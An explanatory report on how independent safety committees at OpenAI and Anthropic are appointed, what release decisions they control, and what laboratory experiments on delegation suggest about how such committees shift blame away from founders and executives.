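# Accountability of independent safety committees at AI companies

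## What are AI companies' safety committees, and who controls them?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence largely decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release. Several have set up a body outside the ordinary chain of management to review these decisions, referred to here as a "safety committee". Some are board committees, which are groups of directors assigned a task by the board of the company or of a foundation that controls it. Others are advisory boards of outside experts, whose advice the company may ignore, or trusts that stand outside the company and hold certain rights over it. The founders, executives and directors who set up a safety committee, and who keep the power to make decisions or appointments, are called its principals.

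OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have unusually elaborate oversight arrangements. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members come from the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has a say in who sits on the company's board. The board also has a safety and risk committee.

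OpenAI's preparations to launch its Astra model in early September 2026 show why it matters who controls these committees. OpenAI had designated Astra as having "critical" cyber capabilities, a level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the framework, which dated from April 2025, set no safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI had announced new protections for Astra and promised to update the framework.

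Suppose a criminal had then used Astra to shut down a hospital's network. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) explained in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. The SSC could have halted the launch but did not. The Foundation's directors had appointed the company's directors, who had a duty to put the mission ahead of profit on safety questions. Each of these people could have blamed another with some justification.

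### Accountability, independence and blame

In 2007, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences, ranging from public embarrassment to dismissal or a court order. An arrangement that lacks any of these parts is weaker than accountability. For example, a company that publishes a safety report but takes no questions about it is only being transparent, and an adviser who asks hard questions but whose judgment affects no one is only giving advice. Bovens also treated accountability as narrower than control, because it covers conduct that a person has to explain afterwards and not the power to stop a decision beforehand.

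A safety committee can be both the forum that demands an account and the actor that gives one. When the SSC questions OpenAI's executives about test results and may block a launch, the executives are the actor and the committee is the forum. But once the committee lets the launch go ahead, it has taken part in the decision, and someone should be able to question it too. The committee's accountability for its own work should therefore be considered separately from the developer's accountability for the release. A committee might answer carefully to the board that appointed it while the company answers to nobody outside, or a court might hold a company to account while its committee did almost nothing.

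Independence can likewise be formal or working. Formal independence is separation on paper, such as having no executives as members, and anyone can check it from a list of members and a charter. Working independence is the ability in practice to get information, to disagree and to stay in office after disagreeing. It is much harder to observe because it depends on budgets, staff, personal ties and what happens in a dispute. If a committee has never quarrelled with management, that may be because management controls it or because the committee is satisfied.

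There are also several kinds of blame. Causal blame concerns whose act or omission contributed to the harm. Moral blame depends on what those people knew, what they could have done and whether they deserve criticism for it. Legal blame depends on which duties a court would find they had broken. Public blame is what voters, customers and journalists actually assign, fairly or not. In the Astra example, the SSC's silence would be one cause of the harm, yet its members might deserve little criticism if executives had kept a bad test result from them. A court could clear everyone while the newspapers blamed Altman alone. Blame shifting occurs when principals receive less blame because someone else took part in the decision, whether or not anyone intended it.

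### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

The SSC initially included members of OpenAI's management. OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May 2024 that its board had formed the committee, led by the board's chair, Bret Taylor, with the directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security also had seats, as did the chief scientist. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Altman, the chief executive, therefore helped review work for which he was responsible, alongside people who reported to him, which in Bovens's terms made the actor a member of the forum.

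The review led OpenAI to change the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, called the SSC an independent board oversight committee and named four members. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman and the employees were no longer listed. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee could, "along with the full board", oversee launches and delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had already reviewed the safety criteria and test results for the model o1.

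This made the committee formally more independent. But it was unclear how far the committee could act without the rest of the board, and much of its information would still come from the executives it was reviewing, although OpenAI also promised it regular contact with the company's safety and security teams.

The committee's position then became part of a larger dispute over OpenAI's legal form. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business, and its leaders first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected. In October 2025, after about a year of review and negotiation, the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

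A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Few large listed companies have taken this form. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* names the software firm Veeva Systems, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. In the same article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference this makes. The directors of an ordinary company could hardly refuse a bid so far above their advisers' valuation, whatever they thought of the bidder, while directors of a public benefit corporation have grounds to consider more than the price.

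The public benefit corporation form changes what directors may consider, but it does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders, who hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors under corporate law. Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation, made this point when it introduced its trust. A company that wants its directors to answer to anyone else has to set up that arrangement itself, as Anthropic did, or accept one from a regulator, as OpenAI did in its negotiation with the two states.

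### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI's main commitments, including those about its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), are in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (27 October 2025). The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, not the company, and oversees safety and security processes for "model development and deployment" across the whole enterprise. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and OpenAI must send the attorney general a copy.

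The chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. He may attend every meeting of that board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. This duty is much stricter than the balancing that an ordinary public benefit corporation requires.

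Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained matching commitments as a condition of not objecting to the deal. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that she has standing because under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A public official can therefore question OpenAI on behalf of people who own no stock in it, which is the relation Bovens had in mind.

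The California memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in its own rights over the company. The attorney general may hire experts to review the matter at the Foundation's expense.

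These terms have gaps. The memorandum sets no fines or other fixed penalties, so a breach would have consequences only if an attorney general went to court. Both offices reserved the right to do so, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. The regular meetings involve a different committee of the Foundation's board, and the SSC itself does not have to report to the attorney general. The memorandum names Kolter as the SSC's chair at the time of the restructuring, but it does not set the chair's term or stop his fellow directors from replacing him afterwards.

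It is unclear whether the agreement guarantees even the SSC's power to halt releases. According to paragraph 11, the SSC "has and will continue to have" that power, but the same paragraph requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. If notice is enough, the Foundation could narrow the committee's powers after giving it. If "will continue to have" is a binding promise, removing the power to halt releases would break the agreement. The San Francisco court would have to decide which reading is right, and it could do so only if someone brought a case.

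The Foundation's control of the company's board is also slightly looser than most summaries suggest. The Foundation has the sole power to appoint directors, but the memorandum does not describe its power to remove them as "sole", and an earlier update from Not For Private Gain described that power as non-exclusive. The Foundation keeps this control only while it holds a special class of stock, Class N, which its board may decide to give up. The clauses on the SSC do not include this condition.

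### One group of directors, two boards

For most of the first year after the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026. So every member of the SSC except its chair was also a director of the company whose safety decisions the committee was reviewing. The memorandum addresses this partly through the mission-only rule and partly through annual training for directors on both boards. The company's own chief compliance officer provides that training with outside lawyers.

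Both agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He sits on the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT. He is a technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. His appointment gave the SSC two members with considerable technical knowledge and no vote at the company, which meets Delaware's requirement of two Foundation-only directors. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair (NFP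 being the nonprofit). A strict reader might object that Christiano was not on the board when OpenAI signed it, though nobody seems to have raised this objection.

It is harder to establish how independent the committee is in practice. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people for its grantmaking, and the SSC's members are part-time directors. The coalition campaigns on this subject and interprets the evidence accordingly, but OpenAI could easily answer the point by naming any such staff. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but still worries about the shared directors, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

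Fortune (2026) reported a different objection from a scholar named Fried, whose paper argues that guardians of this type have harmed both investors and the missions they were supposed to protect. He sees the current directors as no more constrained than those who dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he returned. He concedes that they are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, and Fortune adds that Altman selected the current board. Aprill fears that the directors will be too close to the company to stop it, while Fried objects that little would constrain them if they did act. Both criticisms can apply to the same board, because independence from management does not make a board accountable to anyone else.

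### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework and the 2025 agreements, the SSC can only make release decisions more cautious. A model approved by the chief executive or his delegate is released unless the SSC intervenes, but the SSC has no stated power to overrule a decision against release. Kolter has testified in court that the committee formally requested a delay twice.

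It is less clear whether the SSC must approve each release or may only object to it. The phrase "effective approval right" suggests that the company needs the committee's consent, but a power to require a halt suggests a veto, which would let a release go ahead unless the committee objected. The difference matters a good deal for blame. Committee members would share responsibility for every launch if their consent were required. With only a veto, an outsider could not tell whether a launch went ahead because the members had found the evidence sufficient or because nobody had shown it to them.

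The contract between the Foundation and the company should settle the question, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract's language or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The coalition has also asked for the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the board gave the committee its authority. As of September 2026, the Preparedness Framework still described the company as it was before the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment.

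### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders reasoned that the general public, unlike a company's customers and employees, cannot bargain with an AI developer over the risks its models create. The usual mechanisms of corporate law push directors towards stockholders' financial interests, so Anthropic in effect created a stockholder with other interests.

That stockholder is the LTBT. According to La Nación's account of the company's stock-market filing, the trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which its five trustees vote as a unit. The share lets them elect and remove certain directors, but it carries no economic rights and they cannot sell it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original design, in which the trustees would start with one of five board seats and gain others as time passed and the company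 raised money. They now have a role in filling four of seven. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search of about a year. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the company does not directly control later appointments, but they must consult its directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. The membership has changed a good deal since 2023. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, both from the original five, left around the time that the jurist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, as Anthropic announced. Anthropic has since reported that the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded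 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's background may make him well suited to telling a powerful company what it does not want to hear, but he would still depend on others to explain whether a model's safety tests were sound.

The trustees have fairly broad access to information. Morley and his co-authors describe an agreement that lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major corporate actions. These rights do not let the trustees decide on a release. When Anthropic announced the trust, it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day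 decisions, and that the board would make "the decisions of consequence".

The trust is also unusual in who can enforce it. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which the trustees manage for a stated aim instead of for named beneficiaries, so Delaware law allows the trust agreement to name others who may enforce it. The agreement gives that right to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Members of the public have no such right, even though the trustees are supposed to make the company take the public's interests seriously. The agreements also give no state attorney general a role like the one California's has at OpenAI.

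A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The lawyers present this as a failsafe for an untested design, and the required majority rises over time. An early critique, the online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before Anthropic went public, focused on investors' power over the trust. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing to mean that the founders and employees, voting together, can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker emphasizes how hard it is to change anything, since several parties have to agree. Both accounts can be right, because a coalition of founders and staff would be hard to assemble against the trustees in ordinary times but easier in a crisis, as OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 when they revolted in support of Altman.

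### The seventh director

As it prepared to list its shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026, Anthropic also gave its seven co-founders joint control of a single Class F share, held through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares the public buys. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority decides. While all seven remain at the company, any four of them can therefore direct a majority of the general shareholder vote, including the vote on the directors whom the trust does not elect.

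According to La Nación, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. The other stockholders, among whom the founders have the majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Press reports often say, less exactly, that the trust appoints a majority of the board, or four directors.

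Neither the trust nor the founders can fill four of the seven board seats alone. Each side fills three, and the trust can propose the seventh director, whom the founders can reject through the committee. If the board divided between the two sides, the seventh director would cast the deciding vote. If that seat were empty, the board could split evenly.

The founders' place on the nominating committee comes from an exemption in the stock exchange's rules. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally expects such a committee to consist of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the October filing, Anthropic is a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to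 put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is a co-founder, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust's nominal control of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block the trust's choice for the decisive seat.

If the trustees became convinced that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could ask for the test results and press their view on the directors, but they could not stop the release. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, from NDTV Profit, points out that they could not dismiss the chief executive either. Their remaining option would be to replace the three directors under their sole control. The new directors would still need a fourth vote, and if the seventh director sided with management, the trustees could not replace that person without the nominating committee's consent. Gadinis likewise concludes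 that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority." However, the founders cannot vote out the trust's three directors, which gives those directors some freedom to dissent. That freedom may matter more in practice than the trustees' power to remove directors.

KSL reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, but he expects this to happen well after the years that Anthropic considers decisive for AI.

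### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee is formally independent of management. Unlike OpenAI's SSC, it belongs to the company's own board, whose members owe the ordinary duties of directors of a public benefit corporation. They must balance safety against stockholders' interests, while OpenAI's charter requires its directors to disregard those interests on safety questions.

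Reports on the filing name the committee's members but don't describe any power to delay or halt a release. It is also unclear whether a release must go before the full board. Stokel-Walker found no plain answer in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. Anthropic's prospectus details who elects the directors but is much vaguer about the release decision. At OpenAI, the person who makes that decision and the committee that may stop him are known.

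The bodies also differ in their financial ties to the companies. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their share entitles them to none of its profits. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion. A delay that hurt the company would therefore also shrink the Foundation's charitable funds. That need not corrupt an SSC member's judgment, since the money is not the member's own. The California memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies across the enterprise, but it sets no pay for SSC members and does not forbid them to own stock in the company. Anthropic has observed that companies often pay directors in shares, which ties their interests to those of stockholders.

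| Body | Who appoints its members | Who can remove them | What it may decide | What its members earn or own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, from among its own directors | The Foundation's board; the California memorandum fixes no term | May require safeguards and halt a release; has an "effective approval right" whose exact terms OpenAI has not published | The memorandum sets no pay and no ban on owning stock; the Foundation owns about 26% of the company |
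| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's board chose the first trustees; trustees now elect their successors after consulting the company | Fellow trustees, by not re-electing them when their one-year terms end | Elects and removes three of seven directors and nominates a fourth; cannot halt a release or dismiss the chief executive | No financial stake in Anthropic; the Class T share has no economic rights |
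| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Anthropic's board, from among its own directors | Anthropic's board; whoever elected a member as a director can also end that directorship | Reviews safety and risk for the board; no reported power to halt a release | No reported figure for committee work; companies often pay directors in stock |

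## Does handing a decision to a committee reduce the blame on those who set it up?

In laboratory experiments, people who let someone else make an unpopular decision usually receive less punishment for the result than people who make it themselves. The reduction is largest when the other person had a real choice, but some of it remains even when that person had almost none. Most participants in these experiments were students dividing small sums of money, so the results may not apply to the founders and directors of an AI company, who face reporters, regulators and courts.

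### Why leaders delegate unpopular decisions

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and keep for themselves those that win favour. The political scientist Morris Fiorina gave the idea a modern form in 1982, when he asked why legislators so often give a regulatory agency a general mandate and leave the hard choices to it. One of his answers was that delegating lets legislators "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" for the agency's decisions. A legislator could, for instance, take credit for a law against pollution and then side with angry constituents when the agency closes a local factory.

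In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a scholar of government, describes how officials try to limit blame. They can do so through presentation, for example by making excuses or changing the subject, or through policies that leave little to anyone's judgment. They can also change who is formally in charge, which Hood calls an agency strategy. Creating a separate body to make a risky decision is one example. However, a politician who hands over a decision also gives up some control over it and some of the credit if it turns out well.

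Companies also hand off unpopular decisions to avoid blame. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) mentions a consultancy called the McShane Group, which supplied temporary executives to firms in trouble. It advertised that such an executive could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

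But leaders also delegate for good reasons. A legislature has no time to set emission limits for every chemical, and a temporary executive may know more about insolvency than the person he replaces. OpenAI's directors could have put Zico Kolter in charge of the SSC because he understands machine learning, because his name would help deflect blame after a failure, or for both reasons. An outsider couldn't tell which from the appointment alone. An experiment can remove expertise, workload and every other legitimate reason to delegate, then test whether people still delegate and whether doing so protects them from blame.

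### The Zurich experiment

Bartling and Fischbacher put 144 students from two Zurich universities into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, worth about $2.40 each. One player, the dictator, could choose a fair split of five points each or an unfair split, which gave nine points each to the dictator and a second player (the deputy) and one point each to two recipients. The dictator could also hand the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. Afterwards one recipient, picked at random, could pay a point to take up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. The researchers treated these deductions as a measure of how responsible the recipient held each player.

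Recipients took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split directly. When the dictator delegated and the deputy chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from the dictator, about 69% less, and 3.96 from the deputy. Delegation shifted punishment to the deputy but hardly changed the total the two lost together, which was about 5.0 points when the dictator chose and 5.3 when the deputy did.

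Dictators seem to have expected this. When recipients could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an average of 5.93 points after deductions, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Another 96 students played ten rounds to test whether recipients would see through the tactic with practice. Recipients kept sparing dictators who delegated, and dictators delegated more often, going from 53% of the time in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

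However, delegation did not make the recipients worse off. Among dictators who faced punishment but could not delegate, 38% chose the unfair split. When dictators could delegate, about 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split, because most deputies who received the decision chose fairly. This is a hopeful result for safety committees, whose members may take a decision seriously even if the principals set up the committee mainly to protect themselves.

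The researchers also tried to explain how recipients divided the punishment. They proposed that a person's responsibility depends on how much his action raised the probability of the bad outcome. To estimate what people expected to happen, they paid 32 other participants to guess. On average, these participants guessed that 49% of dictators would delegate, that 38% of the remaining dictators would choose the unfair split, and that 34% of deputies would choose it. These guesses imply that the chance of an unfair split was 36% before anyone acted and 34% once the dictator had delegated, so delegating did not raise it. The deputy then raised it from 34% to 100% by choosing the unfair split, so this measure assigns nearly all the responsibility to the deputy.

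This simple measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, more than measures based on the players' intentions (29%) or on the outcome (21%). But it underestimated the punishment of dictators who delegated. They received about a quarter of the punishment, perhaps because they could have guaranteed a fair split and chose not to. Recipients punished dictators more for leaving the decision to a die with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split than for delegating it to another player. Although recipients could not punish the die instead, they took 2.98 points from a dictator whose die came up unfair, about a third less than the 4.64 points they took from one who chose the unfair split directly.

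If people judge safety committees in the same way, the blame left with the people who set up a committee should depend on whom they appointed. Founders who hand the decision to a committee that will approve anything make a harmful release more likely, so they should keep more of the blame. But observers can hold this against the founders only if they know the committee is weak.

### When the other person has little power

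The deputy in Zurich had the same choice that the dictator gave up, but many advisory boards have much less power. Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman tested an intermediary who could not prevent the harm. Their 236 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, were mostly students. The dictator could again split $20 fairly, or take $9 and give $9 to the intermediary, which left one recipient with $2 and the other with nothing. If the dictator delegated, the intermediary could choose only which recipient got the $2. Everyone knew that delegating guaranteed an unfair result.

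Recipients nevertheless took less from dictators who delegated, $1.92 on average compared with $2.58, a reduction of 26%. They took $1.72 from the intermediary, up from $0.95 when the dictator had made the unfair choice directly. In another version, the intermediary only pressed a button that made a computer choose between the two recipients. The dictator's punishment fell by a similar proportion, although this result is less certain because the sample was smaller. The intermediary's punishment hardly rose. People seem to blame someone who makes a visible choice about a harm, even if that person could not have avoided it.

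Oexl asked some of the intermediaries how much they thought delegation would increase their own punishment. On average they expected an increase of 37 cents, but the actual increase was 77 cents. Very few people answered the question, but someone invited to join a safety committee with little power could easily make the same mistake.

Using an intermediary can reduce the punishment a principal receives even when the intermediary makes no decision. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman 2011), 64 people played a game in which one player could share $10 with a poorer recipient or sell the right to do so to an intermediary. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings. When the first player kept all $10, the reduction averaged $5.22. When the first player sold the right for $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share and the recipient again got nothing,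 but the reduction averaged $4.30.

This smaller effect did not appear in everyone or in every version of the game. Only 28 of the 64 participants punished direct selfishness more harshly than selfishness through an intermediary in most of the cases where they punished the two differently. In a variant where the first player could let the intermediary take money from the recipient, punishment did not fall by a statistically detectable amount. Coffman also found that an intermediary reduced the rewards people gave for charitable donations. Principals who distance themselves from a decision may therefore get less credit for good results as well as less blame for bad ones.

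| Experiment | What the other person or device could do | Average taken from a principal who acted directly | Average taken after delegation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher, one round | Choose the fair or the unfair split | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 69% |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, ten rounds | Choose the fair or the unfair split | 3.43 points | 0.86 points | 75% |
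| Bartling and Fischbacher, die | Nothing; a die decided | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | 36% |
| Oexl, choice | Choose which recipient to hurt more | $2.58 | $1.92 | 26% |
| Oexl, button | Start a random draw | $2.17 | $1.64 | 24% |
| Coffman, game sold for $10 | Nothing; no money was left to share | $5.22 | $4.30 | 18% |

The three experiments differed in their participants, payoffs and rules for punishment, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the largest reductions came when the principal gave another person a real choice. A safety committee that can stop a release is a better check than one that can only advise, but it also makes it easier for the principals to avoid blame.

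That excuse may be fair. If founders have really given up a decision, some of the blame for it should pass to the committee. The problem is when principals keep the power and still lose some of the blame, as Oexl's dictators did when they ruled out a fair result and then let someone else take part of the punishment.

### Delegation can change the decision itself

Delegating a decision may harm the public more by making the decision worse than by misplacing blame. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this to the principal no longer feeling responsible for the outcome and the agent feeling that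 he is only following orders.

The deputies in Zurich behaved better, perhaps partly because the researchers assigned them at random for a single decision. Hamman and colleagues instead let principals choose whom to hire, which gave agents a reason to please them. Safety committee members who need management's goodwill to keep their seats are more like the hired agents. This is one reason it matters that the SSC's chair has no guaranteed term.

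The effect of delegation on decisions also depends on who chooses to delegate. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals either divide the money themselves or have an agent do it. Those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did. People who keep the decision may already be more selfish on average. Any comparison between AI companies with and without safety committees would have a similar problem. If those with committees had fewer accidents, the reason might be that careful founders are more likely to set them up.

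### When delegation brings more blame

An intermediary can also make matters worse for the person who uses one. Garofalo and Rott compared unfair decisions announced by the decision-maker with those announced by a spokesperson. When there was room for shifting blame, the people who lost money punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. Spokespersons were more likely to express regret, while decision-makers were more likely to explain why the decision was necessary. Recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to avoid responsibility. A company that sends its committee's chair to apologize for a failed release could get the same reaction.

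Delegation can also look like a lack of effort. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a game in which borrowers were less likely to repay a loan when the lender had left the lending decision to someone else, and even less likely when the lender had used an algorithm. The money at stake was the same, but borrowers explained that the lender had not seemed very involved.

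In an online survey experiment published in 2016, Oliver James and colleagues asked about a thousand people how much they blamed local politicians in England for badly maintained streets. The researchers varied what they told participants about who managed the work. Participants blamed the politicians less when a unit inside the local government managed it than when the politicians were involved themselves. Contracting the work out to a private firm did not reduce the blame.

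Hiring a contractor did not protect politicians from blame, even though a contractor is formally further from them than an internal unit is. This does not fit the idea that more distance means less blame. Voters may have blamed politicians for choosing the contractor, or for handing a public service to a private business. If people thought about AI companies in the same way, an outside trust would not necessarily protect founders better than an internal committee. But the survey participants read a short description of a problem with roads, and most people would react more strongly to a serious AI accident.

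### From the laboratory to an AI company

Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, pointed out that games of this kind measure blame only indirectly, through people's reactions to an unequal division of money. Keeping most of a windfall is a mild offence compared with releasing a model that helps someone attack a hospital. The dictator in the game also knows exactly who will lose and how much, while an executive who releases a model takes a risk with strangers. People might be less willing to excuse a chief executive than a dictator because the harm is graver, or more willing because he did not intend it.

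Participants in the Zurich and Santa Barbara games also knew the rules, what each player could have done and who had made the choice. The public usually knows much less about the decision to release an AI system. After an accident, people may blame the chief executive because that is the only name they recognize, or they may believe a press release that mentions the committee's approval. Their opinion can also change later, for example if a lawsuit uncovers emails showing that executives kept information from the committee. Players in the games had no hidden evidence to discover.

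The deputy also gained as much as the dictator from an unfair split, so recipients had good reason to see the two as partners. If Anthropic's trustees, who have no such stake, failed to prevent a disaster, people might see them as naive rather than greedy and put more of the blame on the founders. Neither Bartling and Fischbacher nor Oexl tested an intermediary who had nothing to gain.

Safety committees usually have several members, who may disagree. In *Blame and Praise*, Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) came closer to this situation by having five voters vote in sequence on how to divide money between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter separately. Rewarding or punishing the members of a safety committee separately would require knowing how each of them voted.

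Perhaps the most important difference is that a dictator who delegates has no further part in the decision, while at OpenAI the chief executive and the SSC both play a part in a release. Bartling and Fischbacher did not test this arrangement, but their measure of responsibility could help us think about it.

Suppose observers expect a chief executive to approve half of all dangerous models and a committee to stop one in ten of those he approves. The chance that a dangerous model is released is 45% before either decides, 90% after he approves it, and 100% after the committee does too. His approval accounts for 45 of the 55 percentage points of increase, so he bears 82% of the responsibility and the committee 18%. Suppose instead that the committee has a reputation for stopping half of the dangerous models it sees. The chances are then 25%, 50% and 100%, and the committee's share rises to 67%.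 On this measure, a strict committee bears more of the blame for a dangerous model it approves than a committee that approves nearly everything.

### How a committee could make a company less careful

Blame matters partly because the prospect of it makes people careful. An example with invented numbers shows how a safety committee could weaken this incentive. Suppose that a failure would bring the principal a loss of 100, entirely through blame, and that the principal can cut the probability of failure from 10% to 5% by taking care, which means a certain loss of 3. A principal who bears all the blame expects to lose 10 without care and 8 with it (3 from the care itself and 5 from the remaining risk), so is better off taking care.

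Suppose a share *s* of the blame moves to a committee. The principal still loses 3 by taking care, but doing so now reduces their expected blame by only 5 × (1 − *s*). If *s* is above 0.4, this reduction is less than 3, so the principal no longer has an incentive to take care and the probability of failure returns to 10%. The committee must then catch half of the failures before release just to match the 5% rate that a careful principal would achieve alone.

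A committee that catches failures reduces the value of care as well, because some of the principal's mistakes no longer do any damage. If the committee catches a fraction *d* of them, care pays only when

5 × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*) > 3.

If a committee absorbs 30% of the blame and catches 20% of failures, the left side comes to 2.8, so the principal stops taking care. The failure rate without that care is 10%, which the committee reduces to 8%. With no committee, the principal would have taken care and the rate would have been 5%.

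So far the example has assumed that the principal loses nothing when the committee catches a mistake. If each catch instead delayed a launch, and the principal lost more than 20 from the delay, care would be worthwhile again and the failure rate would fall to 4%, lower than with no committee. A committee is therefore more likely to improve safety if the people who submit a model face consequences when it fails review, because they then have more reason to get it right the first time than if it were simply sent back for repairs.

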